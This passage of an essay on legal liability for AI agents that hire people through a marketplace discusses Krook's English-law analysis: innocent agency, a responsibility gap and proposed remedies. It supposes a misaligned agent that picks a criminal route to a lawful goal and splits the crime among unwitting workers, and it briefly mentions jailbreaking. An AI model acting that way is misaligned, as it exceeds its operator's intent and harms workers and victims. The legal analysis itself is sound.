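The shop's owner can sue the worker for the window if she was careless. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but a customer usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's. Even if the worker is a contractor, the paint company would still be liable for its own careless instructions, and after Moffatt the company would be unwise to rely on the excuse that its agent wrote them. The company is also the defendant most likely to have insurance. To prove their case, both the worker and the shop's owner would need the original listing, the photograph and the agent's records, most of which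 the company controls.

### When a crime has no guilty planner

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook uses mainly English law to examine what happens when an agent divides a crime among workers who don't know its purpose.

Under English law, someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime can be guilty as if they had committed it themselves. If the person who carries out the act doesn't know what is going on, that person is an innocent agent, and the law treats the planner as the perpetrator. Krook's example is the old case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison.

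The doctrine places the blame on the person who knew. If an operator orders a crime and an AI agent hires the workers, the operator is guilty, and the use of an agent makes little legal difference. The problem arises when the operator asks for something lawful and the agent chooses a criminal way to get it. The operator didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, the workers didn't know about it, and no court can convict the agent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

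Krook considers five scenarios: a misaligned agent, a criminal user, an unknown user, a group of users and a team of agents. In each, he assesses whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker are liable, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in only one, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and he finds no liability in the other nine.

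The nine outcomes make the liability gap look wider than it is. Five of them concern the agent, which, like any tool, can't be liable in any scenario. Another concerns the unknown user, who may well be guilty but whom the police can't find. Most of the real gap is in the scenario with the misaligned agent, where neither the user nor the developer is liable.

Workers are not always safe from prosecution. An accomplice must know the essential facts of the crime, but Krook notes that deliberately avoiding questions may count as knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar write that workers on RentAHuman have "plausible deniability" because they see only the description of their task. This would protect someone who took an ordinary photograph much better than someone who agreed to impersonate a job applicant. If the user has disappeared, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook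 thinks this could tempt the police to find a way to blame the worker.

The JURIST commentary describes the same gap and argues that it is new, because no earlier tool regularly produced instructions that its user couldn't foresee. But an operator who gives an agent money, a broad goal and no limits may be reckless, even without intending any particular crime. As agents' typical failures become better known, operators will also find it harder to claim that they couldn't have expected them. The gap might therefore narrow somewhat without any new law.

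### Proposed remedies

The table lists the main reforms Krook discusses. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety limits, and strict liability means liability without proof of intent or carelessness.

| Proposal | How it would help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent a legal person | A court could hold it liable directly | It has no freedom to lose, and a user can start a new copy |
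| Register all of a user's agents as one legal entity | Fines could bankrupt the entity, and a known person would stand behind it | The user could leave very little money in it |
| Require a person to approve important decisions | Somebody would have seen the order | Agents make too many decisions, and people may approve them without thinking |
| Treat users like keepers of dangerous animals | Strict liability would apply if the danger was known | An agent may give no warning before it first causes harm |
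| Make jailbreaking a crime | Users couldn't shift the blame to developers | It could punish researchers who test models |
| Strict liability for developers whose agents endanger society | Developers would take more care | They still can't prevent every jailbreak |
| Require workers to check suspicious tasks | Some would refuse or report them | A worker sees only one task |

Krook rejects punishing AI agents. He wants strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and offences for people who knowingly get around an AI system's safeguards. For developers, he draws on Australian law, which lets courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems. A developer that released agents without proper testing could then be reckless even if no single employee was. Developers might reply that they had followed normal industry practice, which is often a defence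 for professionals in English negligence law, provided the practice is logical.

Strict liability for workers seems the least fair of these ideas. It would partly undo the protection for innocent agents and fall on the people who know least and earn perhaps $10 from the job. A duty to refuse plainly suspicious work would be easier to defend.

Human approval may work better on RentAHuman than Krook expects for agents in general. An agent may open hundreds of web pages in an hour, and nobody could usefully approve each one. Agents hire people far less often, and hiring costs money, so an operator could read every listing before the agent posts it. The operator would also see all the tasks together, which no worker can. Approval wouldn't stop an operator who wanted a crime committed, but existing law already covers that person.

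None of Krook's scenarios includes the marketplace as a possible defendant. Yet RentAHuman can see every task an account posts and may have the account's payment details. Requiring the company to verify operators and keep records would address the problem of the unknown user more directly than making workers liable. But this would add costs, and a company with a history of leaks would have to store more personal data. A determined operator could also easily spread tasks over several accounts or websites.
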